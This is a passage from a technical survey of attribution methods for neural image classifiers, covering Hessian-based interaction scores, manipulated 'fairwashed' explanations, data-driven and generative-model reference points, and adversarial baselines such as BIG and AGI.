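Torop and colleagues also used the gradient and Hessian to predict how scores change near an input. For the class score on CIFAR-10 images within a distance of 0.25, the mean squared error was 0.001 with SmoothHess, 0.002 with softplus, and 0.013 with the smoothed gradient alone. SmoothHess was the most accurate in all 18 combinations of dataset, output and distance. But these methods expand around the input itself, so the entire output stays in the zero-order term.

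**A path from the reference.** *Integrated Hessians*, from Janizek and colleagues, applies Integrated Gradients to itself. The relevance of feature $i$ is a function of the input, so the method can ask how much feature $j$ contributes to it. For two different features the answer is

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)(x_j - \tilde{x}_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f\big(\tilde{x} + \alpha\beta\,(x - \tilde{x})\big)}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}\, d\alpha\, d\beta$$

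where $\beta$ is now a position on the path and not the softplus setting. The path can cross kinks that are far from the input. For the neuron $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and the reference (0, 0), the two entries for the pair add up to 0.35 as softplus approaches ReLU, whereas the Hessian at the input gives zero.

The remaining 0.65 goes to entries that pair a feature with itself, which Janizek and colleagues call main effects. In the pay example, Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) likewise gives each feature 3, and the second application splits each 3 equally again. The pair receives 3 of the 6 euros and the two main effects receive 1.5 each, although the Taylor expansion around the same reference assigns all 6 to the interaction. So the two methods define "interaction" differently even when they share a reference. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) derives the Integrated Hessians formulas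 by defining a second-order attribution as one attribution applied to another. For the similarity scores above, each Integrated Hessians entry for a pair is a quarter of its Hessian × Product value, so the pattern is identical.

Janizek and colleagues use a network that computes "exclusive or", whose output is high only if exactly one of two features is on, to argue for integrating along a path. At both (0, 0) and (1, 1) the output is low and flat, so the Hessian at the input is zero. Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) also gives both inputs the same attributions. Integrated Hessians gives a negative interaction at (1, 1), where the features cancel each other's effect. But this result also depends on the reference. If the reference is (1, 0), only the second feature changes along the path to (1, 1), so the interaction is zero.

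In general, a pair of features gets a score of zero if either feature equals its reference value. If a quarter of an image is black and the reference is black, 44% of pixel pairs score zero regardless of the model. When no single reference is natural, Janizek and colleagues average over references from the training set, as Expected Gradients does.

In an experiment on a synthetic task with ten features and twenty interactions, the network was retrained after removing the interactions that each method ranked highest. The error rose faster with the Integrated Hessians ranking than with the ranking from the Hessian at the input, so integrating along the path from the reference point to the input identified the strong interactions better.

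**The Hessian of the loss.** Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, explain the training loss instead of the class score. The loss is curved even for a ReLU network, because it contains a softmax. Its Hessian has a closed form:

$$H = W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)W^\top$$

where $p$ lists the class probabilities and each column of $W$ is the gradient of one class score. They prove that if there are many classes and the network is almost certain of one of them, this Hessian has approximately rank one and points along the gradient. The second-order explanation then looks nearly the same as the first-order one. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, the two differed substantially only when the network's confidence was low.

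With two classes, the formula gives this result at any confidence. If $d$ is the difference between the two class gradients, then $H_{ij} = p_1 p_2\, d_i d_j$, and the slopes of the loss are also proportional to $d$. The entry for each pair of features is therefore only a product of two first-order slopes. The curvature comes from the softmax and contains no information about features that the network itself combines at its kinks.

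### H-Sets: one point to find interactions, another to score them

In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) use different expansion points for different tasks. To find interactions, they compute the Hessian at the input, after replacing ReLU with a smooth function. They start from the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients relevance in one segment of the image, collect the pixels whose Hessian entry with it exceeds a threshold, and repeat the search from those. Each image gets five sets, which can have up to 2,000 features each on ImageNet.

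*H-Sets* scores each set by measuring how strongly the class score reacts to it along a straight path from an all-zero image. It doesn't use the Hessian for this step because the Hessian can vanish where the function is flat. The supplement shows that the all-zero reference is fixed in the algorithm. The main ablations vary the segmentation, the starting pixel, the threshold and the number of sets, but not the reference.

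They evaluated the heatmaps by removing the most relevant pixels, filling the gaps with noisy estimates from the surrounding image, and measuring how far the network's output for the original class fell. These are the results for ImageNet, where higher is better:

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet101 | DenseNet121 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| MoXI (adds image patches one at a time) | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
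| LRP | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| H-Sets, random starting pixels | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| H-Sets | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

H-Sets beat every other interaction method in the main comparison, on both ImageNet and a collection of bird photographs. But DeepLIFT, which doesn't look for interactions, did better on two of the four ImageNet networks. H-Sets also lost much of its lead when the search began at random pixels, and changing the Hessian threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 hardly affected the score. These two results suggest that the first-order choice of starting pixel contributes a good deal, perhaps more than the Hessian. H-Sets takes 16 to 46 seconds per image, while Integrated Gradients takes less than 0.3 seconds.

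Mehrotra and colleagues state that the scores of the sets never add up to more than the difference in output between the input and the reference. This can't hold in general, because they take the absolute value of each reaction. For $x_1 - x_2$, the output is 0 at both (1, 1) and the all-zero reference, but each feature by itself gets a positive score.

### Adversarial references

None of the works discussed here measured how an adversarial reference point changes the heatmap of a second-order explanation. The concern rests on the formulas and on the first-order case. Janizek and colleagues call their method "likely" vulnerable to manipulation, but they mean a dishonest lender who alters a model to hide discrimination, and they too infer this from first-order methods. Torop and colleagues used SmoothHess to construct attacks that, with changes of size 0.2, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to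 38.5%, compared with 42.0% for attacks based on the smoothed gradient alone. This shows that the Hessian helps to find adversarial inputs, but not what happens when an explanation is expanded around one.

A small calculation supports the concern. Take the similarity score $x_1 x_1' + 9\,x_2 x_2'$, and suppose that $x_2$ and $x_2'$ are zero in all the data. Both inputs are (1, 0), so the score is 1, and an expansion near the origin correctly gives all of it to the pair of first features. The nearest root changes the inputs to (0.9, 0.3) and (0.9, −0.3), which never occur. Expanding there gives:

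| Term | Relevance |
|---|---|
| First features, separately | 0.18 |
| Second features, separately | 1.62 |
| Pair of first features | 0.01 |
| Pair of second features | −0.81 |

The expansion is exact and the relevances add up to 1, but the pair that makes the inputs similar receives 1% of the score. Hessian × Product avoids this root because it doesn't search for one.

A nearby reference point can also shrink the terms for feature pairs more than the first-order terms. Halving each feature's difference from the reference divides the first-order terms by two and the second-order terms by four, if the gradient and Hessian stay the same. In a ReLU classifier, if an adversarial root lies in the same linear region as the input, all second-order terms are zero, so the explanation would show no feature interactions, regardless of how the network behaves outside that region.

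## Choosing root points with the help of the data

The function $x_1 + 3x_2$ has the same weights whether or not $x_2$ varies in the data, so a root search based only on the function cannot detect when $x_2$ is irrelevant in practice. Researchers have therefore used the data to learn the direction of the root from covariances, to choose a reference point whose explanation follows the data manifold, and to restrict the search to images that a generative model can produce.

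### What training leaves undetermined

A classifier's outputs on real data barely constrain most of its slopes. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* for a classifier with $D$ input features and a $d$-dimensional data manifold. For any heatmap a manipulator wants to show, there is a second classifier that gives the same output as the first everywhere on the manifold, but whose gradient matches that heatmap with a mean squared error of at most $d/D$ when slopes are scaled to lie between −½ and ½. For images of 1,024 pixels near a 10-dimensional manifold, the error is below 0.01. Similar results hold for Gradient × Input and LRP-ε.

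Their example is a bank that scores loan applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. To hide this discrimination, the bank adds a third feature, the tax paid, which is always 40% of income, and adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score. The extra term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes, but the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax. For a man with an income of 1, Gradient × Input originally gave 0.9 to gender and 0.1 to income. It still gives 0.9 to gender, but now gives 400.1 to income and −400 to tax, so gender looks negligible. Both explanations add up to the score of 1.

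The nearest root is even easier to manipulate. Its distance from this applicant falls from 1.1 to 0.0009, and gender's share of the relevance falls from 99% to less than a millionth.

Anders and colleagues did the same with image classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They trained a second network to reproduce the first network's outputs while producing heatmaps in the shape of the number 42. The heatmaps closely resembled the target, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. The same manipulated network produced misleading heatmaps with the plain gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients.

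According to Anders and colleagues, honest training leaves these slopes essentially random, which would explain some of the noise in ordinary gradient heatmaps.

### PatternAttribution

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt et al., 2017) divides a neuron's input $x$ into a *signal*, which carries the information about the neuron's output $y$, and a *distractor*, which the neuron's weights cancel out. The distractor alone gives an output of zero, so it is a root point. The paper's method, PatternAttribution, estimates the distractor from data and uses it as the root point in deep Taylor decomposition.

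The earlier neuron with weights (1, −1) outputs 1 for the inputs (2, 1). If the first input contains the signal plus some interference, and the second contains only the interference, the neuron recovers the signal by subtracting the second input from the first. The distractor is then (1, 1), and the first input should get all the relevance. But the same weights would also suit data in which the first input contains only interference and the second contains the interference minus the signal. The distractor would then be (2, 2), and the second input should get all the relevance. Nobody could tell which case applies from the weights alone.

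The method needs a trained network and a large sample of training data, and works as follows:

1. Run the sample through the network and record the inputs and output of every neuron.
2. For each neuron, calculate how its inputs vary with its output:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, y]}{\sigma_y^2}$$

3. For the input to be explained, take $a\,y$ as the signal and $x - a\,y$ as the root.
4. Pass relevance backward, giving input $i$ of each active neuron the share $w_i a_i$.

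$a$ is the search direction in the notation of the earlier rules. The shares add up to 1 because the covariance of $w \cdot x$ with $y$ equals the variance of $y$.

For $x_1 + 3x_2$ with $x_2$ always zero, the output equals $x_1$. The covariance of $x_1$ with the output therefore equals the variance of the output, and the covariance of $x_2$ with the output is zero. This gives $a = (1, 0)$ and shares of $(1 \cdot 1,\; 3 \cdot 0) = (1, 0)$. At the input (1, 0) the root is (0, 0), and the relevances are 1 and 0. They stay the same if the weight of $x_2$ is 30, or if $x_2$ is constant at 0.5, where the $z^+$-rule gave 0.4 and 0.6.

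ReLU neurons complicate matters because they only need to cancel the distractor when they are active. Kindermans and colleagues therefore use a separate pattern for active neurons:

$$a_+ = \frac{\mathbb{E}_+[x y] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}{w^\top \mathbb{E}_+[x y] - w^\top \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_+$ is the average over inputs with a positive output before the ReLU, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all inputs. This version can give relevance to a constant feature again. If $x_2$ is always 0.5, a bias of −1.5 cancels its effect, and $x_1$ is equally often 1 and −1, the formula gives shares of 0.4 and 0.6, just like the $z^+$-rule. The constant feature has no covariance with the output overall, but the formula compares active cases with the average over all cases, and the difference is not zero.

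Another limitation is that $a_+$ is the same for every input, so in a network of ReLU neurons, two photographs that activate exactly the same neurons get the same heatmap up to a scale factor. The nearest root of a linear function has this problem too, although PatternAttribution at least takes its fixed shares from the data. Sixt and colleagues found that PatternAttribution's heatmaps hardly depend on the network's later layers.

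### How well the learned roots work

Kindermans and colleagues tested their estimates on VGG-16. They learned the patterns from half of the ImageNet training images, which took three to four hours on four GPUs. After that, each explanation requires one backward pass.

Their first test measures how much information about the neuron's output remains in the estimated distractor. If the split is right, none should remain. They looked for the linear combination of the distractor's values that best predicts the output, and subtracted the resulting correlation from 1, so a perfect score is 1. Random directions scored close to zero. The weight vector, which is the direction of the $w^2$-rule, scored somewhat higher in the first layer but not much higher than random in the higher layers. The learned patterns scored much higher throughout. The simple and two-part versions scored about equally well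 in all but one of the convolutional layers, and the two-part version scored best in the fully connected layers. Kindermans and colleagues derived the patterns by optimising this same score, which gave the patterns an advantage, though the test used new images.

The second test, pixel-flipping, replaced up to 100 squares of 9 × 9 pixels with their average colour. The two-part version did best by a large margin. The simple covariance version did worse than the $w^2$-rule and LRP-0, and beat only a random order. So a root that separates signal from distractor well for most individual neurons doesn't necessarily give a good heatmap for the whole network.

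### Projecting the explanation onto the tangent space

Anders and colleagues keep the expansion point and correct the explanation afterwards. They estimate the tangent space at the input and remove the part of the explanation perpendicular to it. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they fitted a flat surface through the image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. CIFAR-10 has too few similar images for this, so they used an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. They took the tangent space to be the directions in which the rebuilt image changes most when the code changes. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they expect it to be difficult and take a lot of computation for ImageNet.

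In the loan example, the original and manipulated weights both become 0.9, 0.086 and 0.034 after projection, so the discrimination is visible again. For the image classifiers, projection made the original and manipulated heatmaps look similar and also reduced noise. Manipulating the projected heatmaps directly was much harder.

The projection protects the user against a dishonest bank by ignoring everything the model does away from the data, but this can also hide a real danger. Suppose the government raises the tax rate from 40% to 41%. For the man with an income of 1, the manipulated model's extra term becomes 1,000 × (0.40 − 0.41) = −10, and his score drops from 1 to −9. The original model would still give him 1. An auditor could not see this risk from the projected explanation, which is the same for both models, but would have been suspicious of a weight of −1,000 on tax. Similarly, an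 explanation restricted to the data can make an image classifier look sound even when the classifier reacts strongly to a pattern that no training image contains.

Projection can also give credit to a feature that the model does not use. If $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ and the model computes $f = x_1$, the gradient is (1, 0), but projecting it onto the diagonal gives (½, ½). This result is reasonable if the user wants to know how the output varies across the existing data, where the two features are interchangeable, but it is wrong if the user wants to know which feature the model uses.

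### The manifold hypothesis for gradient explanations

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, propose that people find a heatmap more meaningful the more of it lies in the tangent space. A heatmap perpendicular to it points towards unnatural images, and a person would have trouble making sense of it. They measure the alignment of an explanation $E$ by

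$$\frac{\|\mathrm{proj}\,E\|}{\|E\|}$$

where $\mathrm{proj}\,E$ is the part in the tangent space. The result is 1 for an explanation entirely in the tangent space and 0 for one perpendicular to it. For a random explanation, it is about $\sqrt{k/d}$, where $k$ is now the dimension of the tangent space and $d$ the number of input values.

Nobody knows the true manifold of photographs, so Bordt and colleagues trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits, generated new digits with it, and trained a classifier on those. Each digit comes from a code of ten numbers, so the tangent space follows exactly from the derivatives of the decoder, the half of the autoencoder that turns codes into images. For CIFAR-10 and two collections of medical images, they used images that an autoencoder had rebuilt.

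Across six datasets, the plain gradient, Gradient × Input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were all better aligned than random explanations. The plain gradient was the worst of the four. On the generated digits, it averaged 0.31 and Gradient × Input 0.40, compared with about 0.1 for random explanations. Bordt and colleagues then asked people to choose between heatmaps:

| Task | Choices that fit the hypothesis | Other choices |
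|---|---|---|
| Digits: is the tangent or the perpendicular part of a heatmap more meaningful? | 580 | 0 |
| Digits: is the better or the worse aligned heatmap more meaningful? | 315 | 143 |
| CIFAR-10: does Gradient × Input or the plain gradient better highlight the object? | 217 | 36 |

People's unanimous preference for the tangent part in the first task is weak evidence that the heatmap describes the classifier. The tangent space of the digit manifold consists of changes to a digit, so even random noise would look like parts of a digit after projection. The third task has a similar weakness, since Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the image and so tends to show the image's outlines. The second task is the fairest, and the preference there was clear but far from unanimous.

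Bordt and colleagues propose alignment as one criterion for judging explanations, without arguing that existing methods explain well. They suggest studying how alignment relates to other criteria, such as the parameter-reset test.

### Tangentially aligned Integrated Gradients

Simpson, Costanza and colleagues (2025), in *Tangentially Aligned Integrated Gradients for User-Friendly Explanations*, turn this criterion into a rule for choosing the reference point. For an explanation $v$ of the input $x$, they define

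$$\mu_x(v) = \frac{\|\pi_x v\|^2}{\|v\|^2}$$

where $\pi_x$ is the projection onto the tangent space at $x$. This is the square of the ratio that Bordt and colleagues use. The method needs the image, the classifier and an autoencoder trained on similar images:

1. Calculate the tangent space from the derivatives of the decoder, and from that the perpendicular directions.
2. Run Integrated Gradients from a trial reference point and measure the length of the explanation's perpendicular part.
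3. Adjust the reference point by gradient descent to make this part shorter, and repeat.
4. Return the Integrated Gradients explanation from the final reference point.

They tested it on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FER2013, a collection of facial expressions, with a small convolutional classifier for each. On all four, the chosen reference points gave well-aligned explanations, clearly ahead of the standard reference points and of the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Gradient × Input. These are the values of $\mu$ for three example images:

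| Reference point | MNIST | FER2013 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for alignment | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Zero | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Maximum distance | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Uniform noise | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The standard reference points are better than Simpson and colleagues suggest. For a random explanation, the expected value of $\mu$ is $n/d$, where $n$ is the dimension of the tangent space and $d$ is the number of input values. Simpson and colleagues instead compare $\mu$ with $\sqrt{n/d}$, which applies to the ratio without squares. On CIFAR-10, with 144 tangent directions and 3,072 input values, the correct baseline is about 0.05, while theirs is about 0.22. A reference point can therefore score well below 0.22 and still be better aligned than chance.

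A more serious problem is that the study evaluates its results with the same alignment measure it optimises. High values show that the gradient descent worked, but not that the heatmap describes the classifier. The study includes no test of that, such as removing the most relevant pixels.

In the two-feature example, where $x_2$ is always zero, every reference point $(t, 0)$ gives an explanation of $(1-t,\, 0)$ for the input (1, 0), and $\mu$ is 1 for all of them except the input itself. The reference point (0.99, 0) is therefore perfectly aligned, but the relevances add up to only 0.01 of a score of 1. The method generally favours points near the input, because the explanation shrinks as the reference point approaches the input, and its perpendicular part shrinks with it. Simpson and colleagues exclude the input itself as a solution but not points right beside it. They also don't require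 the reference point to be a root or report how much of the score their explanations account for.

### Searching with a generative model

A generative model turns a list of numbers, the *latent code*, into a realistic image. If a search changes the code instead of the pixels, it can only reach images that the model can produce. Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, use this to generate counterfactuals, which are realistic images that resemble the input but belong to another class according to the classifier. Their main generative model is a *normalising flow*, a network that can run in both directions, so every image has exactly one code and nothing is lost in the conversion. The user supplies the image $x$, the classifier $f$, a trained flow $g$ and a target class $t$:

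1. Run the flow backward to find the code $z = g^{-1}(x)$.
2. Change the code by a small step that raises the score for the target class:

$$z \leftarrow z + \lambda\, \nabla_z f_t(g(z))$$

3. Repeat until the classifier is, say, 99% confident in the target class.
4. Return the image $g(z)$.

This is an ordinary adversarial attack except for the change of coordinates, which alters the direction of each step. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to the code, one step with small $\lambda$ changes the image by about $\lambda\, J J^\top \nabla_x f_t$. The factor $JJ^\top$ stretches the gradient along directions in which the data vary and shrinks it in the others. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that for a well-trained flow, the part of the step perpendicular to the manifold vanishes as the data get closer to the manifold.

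For the two-feature function, suppose $x_1$ has a standard deviation of 1 and $x_2$, instead of being constant, has a standard deviation of 0.01. The factor multiplies the slopes 1 and 3 by the variances 1 and 0.0001, so the search moves along (1, 0.0003). It ends almost exactly at (0, 0), and a Taylor expansion there assigns 99.9% of the relevance to $x_1$.

If the function is linear with weights $w$ and the flow matches the data's covariance $\Sigma$, PatternAttribution would give the same root as the latent search. The latent search moves along $\Sigma w$, which is also the covariance of the inputs with the output, the direction PatternAttribution uses. The two methods differ when the function or the manifold is curved, because the latent search can then follow the curve for each image, while PatternAttribution uses the same direction for all images.

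A counterfactual with 99% confidence is not a root, but the search for it crosses a root of the margin between the two classes and could stop there. Dombrowski and colleagues show the difference between the original image and the counterfactual directly, without a Taylor expansion.

### Checking that the result is not adversarial

Dombrowski and colleagues first used a toy problem with a known manifold, a spiral in three dimensions. In 1,000 runs, a search in the original coordinates ended at a median distance of 2.34 from the spiral, while a search in the latent space ended at 0.01.

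They then turned handwritten fours into nines, gave dark-haired celebrities blond hair, enlarged the hearts in chest X-rays, and added or removed pedestrians in video frames of a shopping mall. For the first three tasks, they compared the results with ordinary adversarial images in several ways:

| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a simple classifier trained separately | It accepts the counterfactuals as the target class much more often | Adversarial images can fool other models too, and the one for X-rays is only 70% accurate |
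| Look up the ten most similar images in the dataset | More of them belong to the target class for the counterfactuals | Similarity in pixel values can depend on the background |
| Measure the distance from the original in the latent space | The adversarial images are further away, although they are closer in pixel values | The measurement uses the same flow as the search |

Adversarial changes to the mall images made the original network mark heads where there was nobody, but a second network did not make this mistake. The two networks' outputs largely agreed on the counterfactuals.

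The second-classifier check is the most useful of these because the search never uses that classifier. Dombrowski and colleagues also applied it to an older method by Joshi and colleagues, which adds a penalty for moving away from the original image. A stronger penalty made the results more similar to the original, but the second classifier assigned them to the target class less often. So searching for the nearest point makes the result less likely to pass this check, even when a generative model restricts the search.

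A realistic image can still be adversarial. For example, an ordinary photograph of a cat is on the manifold even if a classifier labels it a dog. *Black-box Adversarial Example Generation with Normalizing Flows* (2020) uses a flow's latent space to find attacks whose changes follow the structure of the image. *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* (2021) changes the latent codes of CIFAR-10 images within a fixed limit to maximize the classifier's error, and calls this a search for on-manifold adversarial samples. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses the same update as Dombrowski and colleagues for any generative model with a low-dimensional latent space, and calls its results "counterfactual attacks". A generative model can therefore keep static out of the root point without guaranteeing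 that the building is gone.

### When the generator makes mistakes

Flows need a lot of memory for large images, so Dombrowski and colleagues use autoencoders or *generative adversarial networks* (GANs) for those. GANs learn to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. A GAN has no built-in way to find the code of an existing image, so the user has to search for a code that reproduces it approximately. In one of their portraits, the GAN failed to reproduce the person's arm, and it also had trouble with highly structured backgrounds.

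Such errors enter the relevance formula. If $z$ is the code found for the input and $z'$ the code of the root, the difference between input and root is

$$x - g(z') = \big(x - g(z)\big) + \big(g(z) - g(z')\big)$$

The first bracket is the reconstruction error, which is unrelated to the classifier's decision. An arm missing from the reconstruction would count as a difference between the input and the root, and it would receive relevance if the classifier is sensitive to those pixels. Dombrowski and colleagues avoid this in their difference images by comparing the counterfactual with the reconstruction instead of the original. The explanation then describes the reconstruction, which differs slightly from the image the user asked about.

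### Generated references for Integrated Gradients

*MedXGAN*, a method for medical images, uses a GAN to produce a reference point for Integrated Gradients. The GAN edits the input into a realistic image for which the classifier's output is about zero, which makes it an approximate root. The path to the input also runs through the latent space, so every image along it should be realistic. Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, give the formula for this *latent Integrated Gradients*:

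$$R_i = (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f(x^{(k)})}{\partial x_i}$$

where $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(m)}$ are the images on the path. This solves the problem of the very dark photographs on the straight line from a black image, but it gives up conservation. Multiplying the average slope by the total change in a pixel is correct only if the pixel changes at a steady rate, and on a curved path it usually doesn't. For the product $x_1 x_2$, take the path $(t, t^2)$ from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The average slopes are ⅓ and ½, so the relevances add up to 0.83 instead of 1.

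Sobieski and Biecek replace the GAN with a *diffusion autoencoder*. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and this version also has a short code, typically of 512 numbers, for the content of the image. They find a direction in the space of these codes that changes the classifier's decision:

1. Make many small random changes to the code of a single image and generate the resulting images.
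2. Record the classifier's score for each, and how different each looks from the original.
3. Train a small network to predict both from the code.
4. Use the gradient of that network as the direction, and move along it until the classifier changes its decision.

This needs only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients. A direction learned from one face also works for other faces. On CelebA-HQ portraits, it changed the decision about age for 96.0% of images and about smiling for 97.5%. On chest X-rays, it changed the decision for 75% to 91% of images, depending on the condition.

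They also measured how realistic the images were and how closely they resembled the originals. An adversarial image could score well on both measures, because it is an almost identical copy of a real photograph. A better reason to trust the results is that the search changes only the short code, which limits its ability to add faint static to the image. When it changed the apparent age of several people, the changes were visible, mainly in the skin and around the mouth.

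The generator also introduces changes that may not affect the classifier's score. In one portrait, removing the smile also slightly altered the hair clip and the eyes. Sobieski and Biecek use a version of latent Integrated Gradients to separate the important changes from the rest. They have no gradients, so for each pair of neighbouring images on the path, they divide the change in the score by the change in each pixel. In their example, the teeth and the tip of the nose received most of the relevance and the hair clip almost none.

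But all pixels change at once, so this quotient is not the slope for one pixel. If every pixel changes at a steady rate, the formula assigns the entire change in the score to each pixel, whether or not the classifier uses that pixel. For $f = x_1$ and a straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs receive 1, even though $f$ does not depend on $x_2$. Any difference between pixels in the heatmap therefore depends on how unevenly they change along the path, which is determined by the generator.

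### Going past the boundary

Some newer methods move even further from the nearest root. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, argue that a latent search usually stops just after it crosses the classifier's boundary, which may differ from the true boundary between the classes. An "8" that the classifier has only just begun to label a "6" may lack important features of a real 6. Their method uses *flow matching*, which trains a network to move points smoothly from one distribution to another. It removes information about the original class from the image's code, adds information about the target class, and repeats both steps if necessary. The result should be a typical member of the target class. They report that adding such images to a classifier's training data can improve it, which mislabelled adversarial copies would be unlikely to do.

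This produces better examples of a class but not necessarily better explanations of a classifier. If the classifier labels an 8 with a small gap as a 6, a user would want to discover that mistake, but a method that continues to a perfect 6 hides it. *LeapFactual* can even use human annotators in place of the classifier.

*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) instead looks for points that remain plausible across different levels of agreement among several models. It trains a flow on the models' level of agreement, so the user can set the counterfactual's robustness without retraining. A point on which many models agree is less likely to exploit a peculiarity of one of them. However, if the user wants to explain one particular model, its peculiarities may be part of the explanation.

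*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) also uses flow matching but moves the image directly from one class to the other, without a latent code. During training, it pairs each image with a similar one from the target class and penalises results that the classifier doesn't assign to that class. The classifier assigned 100% of the generated images to the target class on CIFAR-10 and 99.6% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the generated images were also much closer statistically to real images than those from competing methods.

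This test relies on the classifier being explained, which also helped to train the generator, so an adversarial image would pass. The comparison with real images uses a different network on CIFAR-10, so it is a separate check there, but on MNIST it uses the internal activity of the same classifier.

Sevellec and colleagues also recorded the classifier's decision along the path. In most of their examples, the decision changed early, and the rest of the path only made the new class more convincing. If we used the final image as a reference point, much of its difference from the input would be unrelated to what changed the decision. The root of the margin is where the decision changes, and the image there still looks more like the original than the final image does.

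## Using adversarial inputs as reference points on purpose

Some researchers deliberately choose an adversarial reference point, although this report has so far treated one as a failure of the search. They argue that a classifier's decision depends on which side of a boundary the input lies, so an explanation should compare the input with the nearest point on the other side. The input and the model determine that point, so the user doesn't have to choose a black, blurred or noisy image as the reference.

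### Boundary-based attributions

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, start from a two-class linear classifier. Its gradient is perpendicular to the boundary between the classes, and they regard this direction as the only faithful explanation of the decision. In a ReLU network, the boundary consists of many flat pieces. If the nearest piece lies outside the input's linear region, the gradient at the input is perpendicular to the extension of another piece, which may not be part of the boundary there.

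Wang and colleagues search for the adversarial input $x'$ nearest to the input $x$. Their *Boundary-based Saliency Map* (BSM) is the gradient of the class score at $x'$ instead of at $x$. *Boundary-based Integrated Gradients* (BIG) is ordinary Integrated Gradients along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$, so it also incorporates other pieces of the decision boundary near the input. Finding the exact nearest point is NP-hard and impractical for large networks, so they run three standard attacks and keep the closest result. The reference point therefore still depends on the attacks and the time allowed for them.

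They tested the methods on a standard ResNet-50 and a robust, adversarially trained one, using 1,500 ImageNet photographs in which people had drawn a box around the object.

| Method | Share of relevance in the box, standard / robust | Positive portion of relevance in the box, standard / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| BSM | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 / 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.51 |
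| IG, all-zero reference | 0.50 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.65 |
| BIG | 0.54 / 0.74 | 0.87 / 0.92 |

Moving the gradient to the boundary made no difference to these scores. On the standard network, BIG was slightly better than IG but no better than SmoothGrad, which has no reference point. BIG's large lead in the last column is weak evidence, because nearest roots tend to make relevances positive everywhere. For a linear two-class model, BIG would get a perfect score in this column on any image, wherever the box was.

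BIG solves the colour problem of black and white references, because the attack, rather than the pixel's colour, determines how much each pixel differs from the reference.

### Adversarial Gradient Integration

Pan, Li and Zhu (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, treat a classification as a set of contrasts: the network recognises a koala by telling it apart from every other class. The class probabilities add up to 1, so the gradient for the correct class is minus the sum of the gradients for all the others. Their method, AGI, explains one contrast at a time:

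1. Pick an incorrect class.
2. Move every pixel up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the probability of that class.
3. Multiply each pixel's change by the slope of the correct class's probability, and reverse the sign so that the result runs from the adversarial input to the original.
4. Repeat until the network predicts the incorrect class or the search reaches a maximum number of steps, and add up the results.
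5. Do the same for other incorrect classes and add up the heatmaps.

For ImageNet, Pan and colleagues sampled 20 of the 999 incorrect classes. In one example, contrasting a koala with toilet tissue highlighted only the koala, while contrasting it with a polecat also highlighted the tree trunk. They suggest the trunk matters in the second case because polecats don't live on trees.

They follow the attack's curved path because they expect it to be a straight line in the network's second-to-last layer. In general, the path isn't straight there either. If $J$ contains the derivatives of that layer with respect to the pixels, and $w$ contains the weights from the layer to the class score, a small gradient step moves the layer's activity along $JJ^\top w$, which usually isn't parallel to $w$.

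On 1,000 ImageNet photographs with Inception-v3, AGI scored 0.561 in the insertion test (higher is better), compared with 0.294 for IG from a black image. But the plain gradient scored 0.537. In the deletion test (lower is better), AGI scored 0.048, the gradient 0.036 and IG 0.032. Sampling more incorrect classes improved AGI's insertion score and worsened its deletion score. Pan and colleagues discount very small deletion scores because deleting pixels can itself have an adversarial effect.

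### IG²: a search guided by another image

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, also follow a gradient search, but towards a particular image:

1. Choose an image from another class as a guide.
2. Record the activity it causes in the network's second-to-last layer.
3. Change the explained image in small steps so that its activity in that layer approaches the guide's.
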